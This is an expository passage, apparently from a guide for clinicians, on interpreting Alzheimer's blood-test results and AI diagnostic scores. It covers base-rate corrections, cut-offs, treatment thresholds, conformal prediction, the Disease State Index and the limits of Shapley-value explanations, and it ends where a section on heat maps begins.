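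Among 1,000 patients in a setting with a base rate of 20%, the test identifies 180 of the 200 people with amyloid and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so only 180 of the 260 positive results (69%) are correct. But negative results are more reliable in this setting than at the memory clinic. About 3% of people who test negative here have amyloid, compared with about 14% at the clinic.

*FDA Clears First and Only Single-Biomarker Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease Assessment* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Roche uses the same cut-offs in primary and specialist care. In Roche's clearance study, 21% of primary care participants had amyloid, and 36 of the 46 positive results were correct (78%). In specialist care, 45% had amyloid, and 249 of the 276 positive results were correct (90%).

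The test was about as informative in primary care as in specialist care. In primary care, a positive result was 13.2 times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. In specialist care, this likelihood ratio was 11.1, a difference well within chance. A larger share of the positive results in primary care were wrong because the base rate was lower there.

A difference in base rates can also make a test look less accurate in one ethnic group. Among 110 Black participants in Roche's study, only 6 of 11 positive results (55%) were right, compared with 90% among white participants. The likelihood ratios were almost identical, at 10.8 and 11.0, but only 10% of the Black participants had amyloid, compared with 45% of the white participants. The negative results are more worrying, because the test missed 3 of the 11 Black participants with amyloid but only 18 of the 363 white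 participants with it. Base rates can't explain that difference. It might be due to chance, because 11 people is a very small sample, and a larger study would be needed to find out.

### Moving a probability from one setting to another

A clinician can correct a calibrated score for a different base rate by working with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The correction is

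new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

Suppose our patient's 0.80, or odds of 4, comes from a tool calibrated in a population where 50% had the condition (odds of 1). In her neurologist's clinic, the base rate is 20% (odds of 0.25). Her new odds are 4 × (0.25 / 1) = 1, so the corrected probability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. If the neurologist knows only that the base rate is between 15% and 25%, the corrected probability is between 41% and 57%.

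The old base rate is usually in the paper or regulatory summary that describes the tool. The new one should come from the clinic's own patients or, failing that, from published figures for people with similar symptoms. National figures for everyone over 70 would be too low, since most of those people have no reason to see a neurologist.

The formula can also help explain a local calibration result. In the clinic where 28 of 50 patients had amyloid, the observed odds were 28 / 22 = 1.27, about 0.32 times the odds of 4 that the score implied. If the tool came from a population with a base rate of 50%, a local base rate of 24% would account for the whole discrepancy. The clinic could then multiply the odds of every score by 0.32, which is the same as subtracting 1.15 from the sum z before the logistic function turns it into a probability.

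If half of the clinic's patients have amyloid, however, the cause must be something else, perhaps a different assay or the way the developers trained the model. A correction that works for one score may then be wrong for others. The clinic would have to compare scores with outcomes across the whole range, because a tool's scores can be too high at 0.80 and too low at 0.20.

The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the two places. People with the condition must tend to score the same in one place as in the other, and the same must be true of people without it. Roche's figures can be used to test the correction for positive results. In specialist care, 90% of positive results were right. From this, the formula predicts 75% in primary care, which is close to the observed 78%.

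The base-rate correction works less well between age groups. Among participants aged 55 to 70, 25% had amyloid and 86% of positive results were right. Among those aged 71 to 85, the base rate was 51%, and the formula predicts that 95% of positive results will be right. Only 89% were, so the share of positive results that were wrong was about twice as high as predicted. This happened because false positives were more common in the older group, where 9.7% of people without amyloid tested positive, compared with 3.7% in the younger group. A clinician who sees mostly older patients should treat the corrected figure as an approximation and, where possible, check it against local results.

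### Counting the same evidence twice

Clinicians often adjust a score in the light of other findings, but this goes wrong if the score already includes them. Suppose a multimodal model gives a patient a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, based on her blood test, MRI scan and poor memory test. Her neurologist recalls that such a poor memory result is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and multiplies the odds by 3. The result is 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%, which counts the memory test twice.

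The correct figure is still 80%. If the memory test had tripled the odds inside the model, the blood test and the scan alone would have given odds of 4/3, or 57%. The memory test raised this to 80%, and counting it again adds 12 percentage points without any new evidence.

Choosing a base rate can also lead a neurologist to count the same evidence twice. In C2N's clearance study, amyloid was more than twice as common in people with MCI as in people with subjective decline. A neurologist who starts from the higher rate has already used the poor memory test on which the MCI diagnosis rests, and should not adjust the probability for it again. Similarly, if a model already takes age into account, correcting its score because the clinic's patients are older may count their age twice.

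A clinician needs the list of a model's inputs to avoid counting the same evidence twice. APS2 uses only four blood measurements, so an MRI finding is new evidence. The Boston model accepts so many inputs that little in an ordinary patient record will be new if the clinic has entered everything. If the clinic left out an input, the clinician can use it to adjust the score or, better, enter it and run the model again.

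New evidence can still overlap with what is already in the score. A second p-tau217 test from another manufacturer measures largely the same thing as the first. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a positive APS2 and a positive Elecsys result would raise a 50% probability to 99.8%, but whatever makes one test falsely positive may also affect the other. Multiplication is exact only if one result does not help predict the other, both among people with the disease and among those without it. When two findings usually occur together, such as a small hippocampus and a poor memory, the product will probably be too high.

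### Cut-offs and intermediate results

Most clinicians see a label such as "positive" next to the number. PrecivityAD2 and Elecsys pTau217 each have two cut-offs, which give three possible labels. Their FDA summaries report the following results.

| | PrecivityAD2 (APS2, 0 to 100) | Elecsys pTau217 (picograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,142 | 958 |
| Base rate of amyloid | 53% | 39% |
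| Lower and upper cut-off | 27.5 and 66.5 | 0.223 and 0.378 |
| Label between the cut-offs | likely positive | intermediate |
| Share of results between the cut-offs | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Amyloid present after a positive result | 97.6% | 88.5% |
| Amyloid present after a result between the cut-offs | 77.3% | 37.7% |
| Amyloid absent after a negative result | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Likelihood ratio: positive, between, negative | 37, 3.1, 0.07 | 11.8, 0.93, 0.08 |

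The clearance studies don't show that either PrecivityAD2 or Elecsys is the better test. PrecivityAD2 looks much better at confirming amyloid in the overall results, but C2N used spinal fluid as the reference standard for 933 of its 1,142 participants, whereas Roche used PET for everyone. Among the 209 people whom C2N compared with PET, 67 of 74 positive results were right (90.5%), and the likelihood ratio was 11.3, almost the same as for Elecsys.

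The results between the cut-offs differ more. An intermediate Elecsys result barely changes the probability, from 39% to 38%. A likely positive APS2 raised it from 53% to 77%, but much of that rise came from the people tested against spinal fluid. With PET as the standard, the likelihood ratio was only 1.6, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.8. That interval includes 1, the value at which a result doesn't change the probability. A likely positive APS2 therefore leaves a neurologist uncertain about what a PET scan would show.

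A patient's other conditions can also affect how likely this label is to be right. C2N's study included 186 people with depression, of whom 39% had amyloid. Of the 28 who got a likely positive result, 16 (57%) had amyloid. Their reports would use the same wording as everyone else's.

If our patient's 0.80 is an APS2 of 80, it is a positive result. In people with MCI, 187 of 191 positive results were correct, so the probability that she has amyloid is close to 98%. It may be slightly lower, because 80 lies in the lower half of the positive range. If testing had found only subjective decline, the probability would be 90% (28 of 31).

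A score's cut-offs can change while its name stays the same. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *PrecivityAD2, Plasma* (2024) lists a single cut-off for the earlier laboratory version, with scores up to 47 negative and those from 48 positive. A score of 40 is therefore negative on that version but likely positive on the cleared one. C2N was still offering the earlier version in August 2026, according to Practical Neurology, so clinicians should check the number and the test version as well as the label.

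Manufacturers also choose their cut-offs for different reasons. C2N chose 27.5 and 66.5 so that PrecivityAD2 would perform about as well against PET as Fujirebio's spinal-fluid test. Fujirebio's own blood test, the Lumipulse ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42, has a middle range from 0.00371 to 0.00737. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* calls a result in that range indeterminate and says clinicians should consider further testing. Roche's older test for another form of tau, p-tau181, has only one cut-off, at 0.722 picograms per millilitre, according to the FDA. A patient with 0.72 is therefore negative and one with 0.73 is positive, although the two values are practically the same.

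A middle range between two cut-offs avoids such abrupt changes, but patients who fall within it get no answer. Moving the cut-offs further apart makes the remaining positive and negative results more reliable but puts more patients in that range. A published accuracy figure that excludes these patients can therefore look impressive simply because it leaves out the difficult cases.

### How accurate a blood test needs to be

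*Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers*, by Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, is the association's first guideline on blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, published in July 2025. Consultant360's *Alzheimer’s Association Issues First Guideline for Blood-Based Biomarker Testing* reports that it draws on a systematic review of 49 studies of 31 tests. The panel members did not know which test they were judging. They also declined to recommend particular brands because, the association says, it was too early to rank them.

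The Alzheimer's Association guideline sets two standards for blood tests. For triage, where a negative result can rule out Alzheimer's pathology, a test needs a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 75%. A positive result then needs confirmation by another method. To replace PET scans or spinal fluid tests, a blood test needs at least 90% on both measures. Brady, in *Alzheimer’s Association publishes blood-based biomarker guidance*, quotes the Association's warning that many commercial tests do not meet these thresholds.

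A test with two cut-offs can meet or miss the guideline's standards depending on how one counts intermediate results. If every result above the lower cut-off counts as positive, Elecsys has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 73% in the clearance data, just short of the triage standard. If we leave out the fifth of patients with intermediate results, the figures are 93% and 92%, which meet the standard for confirmation. PrecivityAD2 reaches 94% and 89.8% by the first method, just below the standard for confirmation, and 92% and 98% by the second. A manufacturer's statement that its test meets the guideline is therefore hard to interpret without the share of intermediate results.

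The earlier laboratory version of PrecivityAD2, which had no middle range, performed well by comparison. LabMedica's *Blood Test Accurately Detects Brain Amyloid Pathology in Symptomatic Patients* reports 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity against PET, which would just meet the standard for confirmation without excluding any patients.

The guideline applies only to people with objective cognitive impairment in specialist care. The base-rate calculation shows why this restriction matters. The test in that example had exactly the accuracy required for confirmation, yet the share of its positive results that were wrong rose from 7% at a base rate of 60% to nearly a third at a base rate of 20%. The Association is preparing a separate decision tool for primary care, according to Dementia Researcher, a British news site.

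Triage has the opposite weakness. Suppose 70% of patients have amyloid, as among the people with dementia in C2N's study. If a test only just meets the triage standard, 7% of all patients would test negative despite having amyloid, and 22.5% would test negative and not have it. Almost a quarter of negative results would therefore be wrong. When a patient with typical symptoms of Alzheimer's disease tests negative, the neurologist still has good reason to order a PET scan or a spinal-fluid test.

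### From a probability to a treatment decision

None of these cut-offs tells a clinician when to treat. That depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition, L the harm of leaving an affected person untreated, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. Withholding treatment has an expected harm of p × L, and giving it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

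p = H / (H + L).

Treatment is the better choice only when the probability is above this threshold. A drug that removes amyloid, for example, can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and it doesn't benefit a person without amyloid. If our patient and her neurologist consider unnecessary treatment three times as harmful as a missed opportunity to treat, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If they consider the two mistakes equally bad, it is 0.50. For a harmless step such as a follow-up visit, missing the disease might be nine times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, and the threshold would be only 0.10.

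The same calculation shows when another test is worthwhile. If the threshold is 0.75, a positive APS2 in a patient with MCI leaves little doubt, because the probability of amyloid is about 98%. A "likely positive" result is less clear. In people with MCI it was right in 80% of cases, slightly above the threshold, but across all stages the figure against PET was 57.5%, clearly below it. A scan could then change the decision, so it would be sensible to order one before starting treatment, unless the patient has already decided against the drug whatever the result.

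The probability must also refer to what treatment would change. C2N tested 183 people aged 70 to 85 without cognitive impairment, and a third had a positive or likely positive APS2. If the symptoms or the MRI scan point to another disease, our patient's neurologist should therefore use a lower figure in the formula, even if her probability of amyloid is 98%.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

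The simplest way for a tool to show how precise a score is would be to print an interval around it. C2N examined how wide that interval would be for APS2 if it reflected only laboratory error. The company added random errors of a realistic size to the four measurements from each of the 1,142 people in its clearance study and recalculated each person's score 100 times.

For people with a typical score between 27.5 and 66.5, the range containing 95% of the recalculated scores was about 22 points wide in the best case and 93 points, nearly the whole scale, in the worst. Two people with the same score can have ranges of different widths, because different combinations of the four measurements can produce the same score.

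When a score falls near the lower cut-off, C2N's laboratory measures the two forms of tau again and averages the results, which reduces instrument error. But the second measurement uses the same processed sample, so it can't correct an earlier mistake, such as leaving the blood standing too long.

An interval for laboratory error also leaves out other kinds of uncertainty. A model might have given a different score if its developers had trained it on different patients. They can estimate how much the score would vary by retraining the model many times on random selections of the original patients and reporting the range of scores. Such an interval might show that our patient's 0.80 could have been as low as 0.70 or as high as 0.88. It would still be misleading if all the original patients differed from her in some important way.

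The tool can also abstain, giving no answer when the evidence is weak. The blood tests with two cut-offs already do something similar, and their clearance studies show how much it helps. If Roche's Elecsys test had to give every patient a yes or no using one of its two existing cut-offs, at most 86% of the answers would be right, compared with 92% when intermediate results are left out. For PrecivityAD2, the corresponding figures are 92% and 95%. However, between a sixth and a fifth of patients get an intermediate result and need another test or must wait.

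For a model that distinguishes several diseases, it may be more useful to report a prediction set, which is a list of plausible diagnoses built to contain the correct one in, say, 90% of patients. One way to produce it is conformal prediction, in which the developers take 100 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data and record the score the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. If the tenth-lowest of these scores is 0.15, the tool lists every diagnosis that scores at least 0.15 for a new patient. If our patient had 0.60 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.25 for vascular dementia and 0.10 for Lewy body dementia, her list would contain the first two.

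The method works even if the scores are not calibrated, but new patients must resemble the 100 on whom the developers set the limit. The 90% is also an overall figure and may not hold within every group of patients. A list that almost always includes Alzheimer's disease can reach 90% overall while regularly omitting a rare disease. Patients with two diseases at once are common in memory clinics and require a more complicated version of the method.

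We can get some idea of how well prediction sets work in dementia by treating the blood tests' three labels as sets: amyloid, no amyloid, or either. The set then contained the right answer for 96% of the people in C2N's study and 94% of those in Roche's. These tests have only two possible right answers, so the figures do not establish that the method would work for ten causes of dementia. The problem with small groups appears in Roche's study, where the set was right for only 8 of the 11 Black participants who had amyloid.

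## Reading an explanation that lists each test's contribution

Even a well-calibrated score does not show why a patient received it. A list of each test's contribution can help. Sometimes the list shows the tool's actual arithmetic, but more often a second program estimates how the inputs affected the score from a model too complex to write out. These estimates are easy to misread.

### A score that shows its working

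The Disease State Index is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a patient's results resemble those of earlier patients with a disease. Researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, developed it for memory clinics. One of their requirements was that a clinician should be able to check the result with pen and paper, according to *Disease State Index and Disease State Fingerprint* (Mattila, 2013). Combinostics now sells the index as part of its cNeuro software, which hospitals in Europe and the United States use, according to *Precision medicine in neurodegeneration* (2023).

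The calculation begins with each test on its own. It treats the patient's result as if it were the cut-off between healthy and ill, and counts the mistakes this cut-off would cause among people with a known diagnosis:

fitness = FN / (FN + FP).

FN (false negatives) is the share of affected people the cut-off would miss, and FP (false positives) is the share of unaffected people it would wrongly flag. Mattila gives the example of a patient with brain shrinkage. Of 42 people with the disease, 24 had less shrinkage than this patient, so FN is 57%. Of 40 people without it, 4 had more, so FP is 10%. The fitness is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.10) = 0.85, which is high because many affected people have less shrinkage than the patient and few unaffected people have more.

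The second formula measures how well the test separates the two groups in general, whatever this patient's result:

relevance = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a relevance of 0.6, and a coin toss has a relevance of 0. The index is the average of the fitness values, with more relevant tests counting for more:

index = Σ(relevance × fitness) / Σ relevance.

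Suppose our patient has three results.

| Test | Fitness | Relevance | Relevance × fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Hippocampal volume | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Spinal-fluid amyloid | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 0.97 |

Her index is 0.97 / 1.5 = 0.65. Her memory and hippocampus resemble those of people with Alzheimer's disease, but her amyloid result does not.

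If she had declined the lumbar puncture, the index would be (0.54 + 0.35) / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.81. The software skips missing results and averages the rest, so her index would be higher only because it left out the lumbar puncture result, which had lowered it. Before comparing two patients, or the same patient before and after a new test, a clinician should check that both indexes include the same tests.

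The software also lets users remove a result they distrust. If our patient took the memory test without her hearing aids, her neurologist could leave out that result, and the index would fall to (0.35 + 0.08) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.48. This means almost all the evidence for Alzheimer's disease came from one test, which she may not have heard properly.

### Reading the coloured boxes

Mattila displays the calculation as a tree of coloured boxes called the Disease State Fingerprint. The top box shows the total index. The boxes below it represent groups such as memory tests or MRI measurements, and the outermost boxes show the patient's original results. Colours run from blue, for results typical of unaffected people, through white to red, for results typical of the disease. The size of each box shows its relevance. Mattila avoided traffic-light colours because colour-blind users would struggle to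 tell them apart.

Our patient's memory test would appear as a large, deep red box, her hippocampal volume as a slightly smaller and paler red box, and her amyloid result as a smaller blue box. A tiny red box deserves little attention, even if it is deep red, because it marks an abnormal result on a test that barely separates the groups.

The boxes are most informative when the index is close to 0.5, because such a value can mean either that the evidence conflicts or that there is hardly any. Two equally relevant tests give an index of 0.5 when their fitness values are 0.9 and 0.1, and also when both values are 0.5.

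*Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019) describes a 76-year-old woman in a trial of PredictND, a tool built on the index. Her index was 0.51. She had a perfect score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) but recalled only one word out of ten, so her display presumably contained both red and blue. She still had MCI after two years but had Alzheimer's dementia after three. A clinician who looked only at the index could have missed her poor recall.

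The tree also affects the arithmetic. Suppose our patient had taken three similar memory tests, each with a fitness of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.6. Averaging them separately with the other two results would raise her index from 0.65 to 0.76, even though the extra tests add little new information. *Prediction models for dementia and neuropathology in the oldest old* (Hall, Pekkala and colleagues, 2019) explains that the software groups related tests to prevent this. It combines the memory tests into one result, works out that result's fitness and relevance, and repeats the process at each level up to the top. A clinician checking a large tree by hand must do the same, because a single average over all the tests will not reproduce the total.

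There is no fixed rule for arranging the tree. Mattila calls the procedure ad hoc and recommends a structure that specialists find reasonable. Two clinics that group the same tests differently may therefore get different totals for the same patient.

The size of a box depends on which groups the software is comparing. In *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier*, Tolonen, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2018) tested a version for several diagnoses in 504 patients from Amsterdam. For spinal-fluid markers, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 87.6% in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, a relevance of about 0.75. In distinguishing Lewy body dementia from vascular dementia, it was 51.6%, a relevance of about 0.03.

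A test's contribution also depends on the outcome being predicted. Hall and colleagues found that, among people aged 85 and over, cognitive tests predicted dementia but not the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease, while the *APOE* ε4 variant predicted the brain changes but not dementia. Before concluding that a test is important, a clinician needs to know what the tool was designed to predict and in whom.

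### Why the index is not a probability

Mattila, Koikkalainen and colleagues (2011), in *A Disease State Fingerprint for Evaluation of Alzheimer's Disease*, warn that the index cannot be considered the probability of having the disease. Like BrainSee's similarity score, it measures resemblance. They deliberately removed the base rate from the fitness formula, so the same results produce the same index whether 5% or 50% of a clinic's patients have the disease.

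Averaging also differs from how probabilities combine. Suppose two independent tests each imply an 85% probability when the base rate is 50%. Together they give odds of (0.85 / 0.15)² ≈ 32, or a probability of 97%, whereas their average is still 85%.

Results from Amsterdam illustrate the difference. Tolonen and colleagues gave each patient the diagnosis with the highest index. In the half of patients whose highest index was at least about 0.79, this diagnosis was correct 95% of the time. In the quarter with 0.85 or more, it was correct 99% of the time. These figures come from a specialist centre where each patient had a single recorded diagnosis, so other clinics cannot use them to convert an index into a probability.

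Later papers sometimes present the index as a probability, which its formula does not justify. For example, *Computerized decision support to optimally funnel patients through the diagnostic pathway* (2024) describes an invented patient whose index for Alzheimer's disease rises from 0.55 to 0.71 after a spinal-fluid test, and calls both numbers probabilities.

A clinic can obtain a probability by looking up how often the tool was right in similar cases. *Selection of memory clinic patients for CSF biomarker assessment* (Rhodius-Meester, van Maurik and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "probability of correct class". If a patient's best match has an index of 0.75 and the second best 0.67, the tool finds earlier patients with a similar highest index and a similar gap, and reports the share it classified correctly. This answers the clinician's question more directly, but "correctly" means that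 the tool agreed with the clinical diagnosis. The share also depends on the mix of diseases among the earlier patients, and over half of the people in that study had Alzheimer's dementia.

### Shapley values for opaque models

A neural network such as the Boston model has no short list of weights to display, so developers often explain it with Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes the test results as the team members and the model's output as the winnings. The most common software for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

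Suppose an opaque model gives our patient a score of 0.80 from a blood marker and a memory test. Without either result, the score would be a baseline of 0.40, perhaps the average in a memory clinic. With only the blood marker it would be 0.70, and with only the memory test 0.55. How much a result adds to the score depends on whether it enters first or second, so the method averages its contribution over both orders.

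| Order | Blood marker adds | Memory test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood marker first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Memory test first | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.275 | 0.125 |

The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between the baseline and the score. A clinician can easily check the list by adding the contributions to the baseline, and should ask why if the total does not equal the score.

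The list may use a different scale from the probability score. Some tools divide up z, the sum that the logistic function converts into a probability. In the invented formula for C2N's blood test, z was 1.39, with tau contributing 1.32 and the amyloid ratio 0.27, starting from −0.2. On the probability scale, their Shapley values are about 0.29 and 0.06, starting from 0.45. Both versions are correct, but a reader who took 1.32 for a change in probability would badly misread the list.

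The number of combinations doubles with every additional input. Ten inputs give 1,024, and the 391 non-imaging inputs of the Boston model would give more than 10¹¹⁷. Software therefore has to estimate the values for most large models, usually from a sample of combinations. Efficient shortcuts exist for models built from decision trees, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*. When the software uses random samples, two runs for the same patient can give slightly different lists, and a small gap between neighbouring tests on a list may come only from the sampling.

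### When tests overlap

Suppose the laboratory adds a second blood marker that carries exactly the same information as the first. The score stays at 0.80, and either blood marker alone would still give 0.70. But each blood marker now adds something only if it enters the calculation before the other, so each contributes 0.14, while the memory test contributes 0.12. Before the second marker was added, the blood result contributed more than twice as much as the memory test. Now the list seems to show three weak pieces of evidence of similar size.

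The remedy is to add up the contributions of related tests before judging their importance. Together the two blood markers contribute 0.28, close to the original 0.275. In dementia, the contributions of hippocampal volume and other measures of shrinkage can be added together, as can those of several word-list tests. A clinician who reads each line separately could wrongly conclude that the scan or the memory examination hardly mattered.

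Versions of the method also differ in how they treat overlapping tests. To estimate what a model would do without a result, the software replaces that result with other values. The marginal, or interventional, version uses values from other patients, regardless of this patient's other results. This can create implausible combinations, such as severe shrinkage on one measure of the hippocampus and none on another. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the patient's other results, but these are hard to estimate.

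The choice can change what the list means. If a model uses only the first of the two identical blood markers, the marginal version gives that marker all the credit and the second none. The conditional version splits the credit equally because either result reveals the other, so the list shows a contribution from a test that the model never used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, the versions can differ by any factor.

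Both versions are valid. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that splitting the credit helps detect a model that relies indirectly on a characteristic such as ethnicity. A neurologist who wants to know which results entered the calculation needs the marginal version. The tool's documentation should state which version the tool uses.

Some researchers object to Shapley values more fundamentally. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that even with two inputs, the more influential one does not always receive the larger value, and that the problem grows as the inputs become more correlated. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which an input is relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. An irrelevant input can still receive a larger Shapley value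 than a relevant one.

Shapley values correctly divide the score among the tests according to an agreed rule, but a clinician can misread the list by assuming that the test at the top decided the result. The clinician can check this by running the model again without that test and seeing whether the result changes.

### What the list compares the patient with

Every contribution is a difference from a baseline. Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the score for every point a patient loses on the MMSE, and a patient scores 24 out of 30. In the Amsterdam data, the average was 28 among controls and 21 among people with Alzheimer's disease. Her result raises the score by 0.16 if the baseline is the control average, but lowers it by 0.12 if the baseline is the Alzheimer's average. The final score is the same in both cases because the baseline score changes too.

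A baseline of zero would be worse, since it compares her with someone who answered every question wrong. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* warns that zero often has an arbitrary meaning and that there may be no single baseline that represents missing information. Many developers first rescale each input so that zero means average. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that this can also mislead, partly because the user cannot choose the score from which the list starts. An average patient in a specialist clinic may already have a score well above 0.5.

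*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an experiment with integrated gradients, a related method that follows the model's output as the inputs move from the baseline to the patient's values. Switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the direction of most contributions. According to the paper, this is not an error, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered, but users must be told which baseline is used.

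The problem also arises in simple models. In the Disease State Index example, replacing our patient's amyloid result with a neutral fitness of 0.5 would give an index of 0.73, so the result seems to have lowered her index by 0.08. Leaving the test out would give 0.81, which makes the reduction seem to be 0.16. Her neurologist can see both calculations in full but must still decide which comparison is useful.

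### What the list cannot show

A test's contribution describes its effect on the model's score, not the cause of the disease. A poor result on a memory test can raise the score for Alzheimer's disease, but it does not cause the disease, and practising word lists would not cure it. Similarly, if a drug lowered a patient's level of the blood marker p-tau217, the model's score would probably fall, but only a clinical trial could establish whether the drug also lowered the risk of dementia.

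An accurate list doesn't make the score right, since the list reproduces any bias the model learned in training. It may still help a clinician find a mistake, for example when the largest contribution comes from a value that the laboratory reported in the wrong units. But a list of medically sensible tests is not evidence that the model weighted them properly.

A test's contribution also does not show how much the score would change if the result were different. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* explains that Shapley values do not support statements about such changes. In our example the blood marker contributed 0.275, but without it the score would fall by 0.25, from 0.80 to 0.55. If the marker were 10% lower, the score might hardly change or might drop sharply, depending on how the model responds to values in that range. The neurologist can find out only by entering the new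 value.

### How stable the lists are in dementia models

A useful explanation should not change much between patients with similar test results and scores. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (2024) calls this stability and measures it by comparing the explanations for neighbouring patients. Explanations should also be stable across clinics, because a list of contributions that changes with the dataset may reflect local practice as much as the disease.

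*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared explanations in two research cohorts, ADNI and OASIS-3. The MMSE had the largest overall influence in both. SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the inputs almost identically within each cohort, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96, but the order of the less important inputs differed between cohorts. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but it is limited evidence because both measure departures from a baseline and could share the same distortion.

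The MMSE's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because clinicians usually know a patient's cognitive results when they make the diagnosis on which a model trains. A model that relies heavily on the MMSE may therefore be reproducing how clinicians diagnose dementia rather than providing independent evidence of the disease. The first entry in the list is probably reliable, but a neurologist learns little from it. She might learn something new from the lower entries, but those changed between cohorts.

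*Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) found similar input rankings in models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease and models that predict its course. The paper's explanation is that future impairment depends mainly on current impairment. But some of the stable inputs were administrative codes, labelled PACKET, which reflect how researchers collected the data. A model can rely on the same irrelevant code every time, so a stable list may be consistently misleading. A clinician who sees an input with no medical meaning near the top should distrust the score and report it to whoever maintains the tool.

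Researchers have rarely tested several explanation methods together for robustness, according to *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*. Clinicians also need to know how stable the list is for an individual patient. When developers retrain a model many times to put an interval around its scores, they could also report how often the same three tests ranked highest. If our patient's blood marker ranked first in 95 of 100 versions, her neurologist could take its position seriously, but the order would mean little if first place kept shifting among three tests.

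### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Most dementia researchers have added explanations to complex models. The 2026 review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found 24 studies on explainability, all published since 2021, and almost all applied their explanation methods after training the model. Seven used SHAP and six used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's.

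The case for an interpretable model is that its explanation cannot differ from its calculation. With the Disease State Index, a clinician can trace any surprising total back to a raw test result. The formula also prevents some results that make no medical sense. Mattila shows that when training data are sparse, an ordinary estimate of the probability of disease can fall as the hippocampus shrinks further, even though more shrinkage indicates more damage. The index's fitness value can only rise or stay level as the hippocampus shrinks. The disadvantage of this restriction is that a measurement that is abnormal at both extremes, such as hours of sleep, has to be split into two.

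A more serious objection is that the index considers each test separately and so, as Tolonen and colleagues acknowledge, cannot learn that the meaning of one result depends on another. A complex model can learn such connections if it has enough data, and SHAP can then approximately explain its output. If the complex model is much more accurate, insisting on a simple one would lead to more wrong diagnoses.

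The available comparisons do not show such an advantage. Mattila used data from 344 people with MCI, of whom 154 developed Alzheimer's disease. The index had an AUROC of 0.75. A support vector machine, a more complex method that seeks the best boundary between two groups, also reached 0.75, while a Bayes classifier reached 0.76 and logistic regression 0.69. On three public datasets for other diseases, the index was correct in 75% of diabetes cases, 81% of heart disease cases and 84% of hepatitis cases. The best published methods reached 78%, 85% and 90%, but researchers had tuned those methods to each problem.

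Tolonen and colleagues compared the index with RUSBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and can learn how tests interact. The task was to distinguish between four types of dementia and healthy controls. The index correctly classified an average of 82.3% of the people in each group, compared with 75.5% for RUSBoost and 20% expected from guessing. RUSBoost did better with some smaller sets of tests, including cognitive tests combined with spinal fluid.

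Both comparisons come from the team that developed the index, and two of Tolonen's co-authors founded Combinostics and hold shares in it. The datasets were also small. Only 24 of the 504 Amsterdam patients had vascular dementia, which gives a complex model little chance to learn how the disease varies between people. The results show that simple models can compete on a few hundred patients with a few dozen measurements, but not whether they would do so on a dataset as large as the Boston model's, which covers 51,269 people. The Boston model's published figures can't answer that either, because they come from different patients and a different task.

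Even the index is not fully transparent. Automatic MRI measurements were its most useful single source of data in Amsterdam, and leaving them out reduced the average from 82.3% to 73.7%. They come from six image-analysis methods that no clinician could check with pen and paper. A clinician can see how a hippocampal volume affected the total, but she still has to open the scan to check whether the software outlined the hippocampus correctly.

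Tolonen and colleagues suggest combining a complex model with an interpretable one. A clinic could, for instance, run both and look more closely at patients for whom they disagree. If the clinic can buy only one and both are about equally accurate in patients like its own, the interpretable model is the better choice because its errors are easier to trace. If independent tests show that the complex model is clearly more accurate, those results are the reason to use it, and its list of contributions mainly helps clinicians spot faulty inputs.

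## Reading heat maps, similar cases and written explanations

A list showing how much each input contributed to the score works when every input has a name, such as "memory test result". A brain scan consists of millions of voxels (three-dimensional picture points), so a list of them would not be useful. Many tools therefore show the voxels' influence on the score as a heat map, a coloured overlay on the scan. Others show stored cases that resemble the patient, or add a written report. All of these can look convincing even when they misrepresent how the model calculated the score.

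### How software makes a heat map

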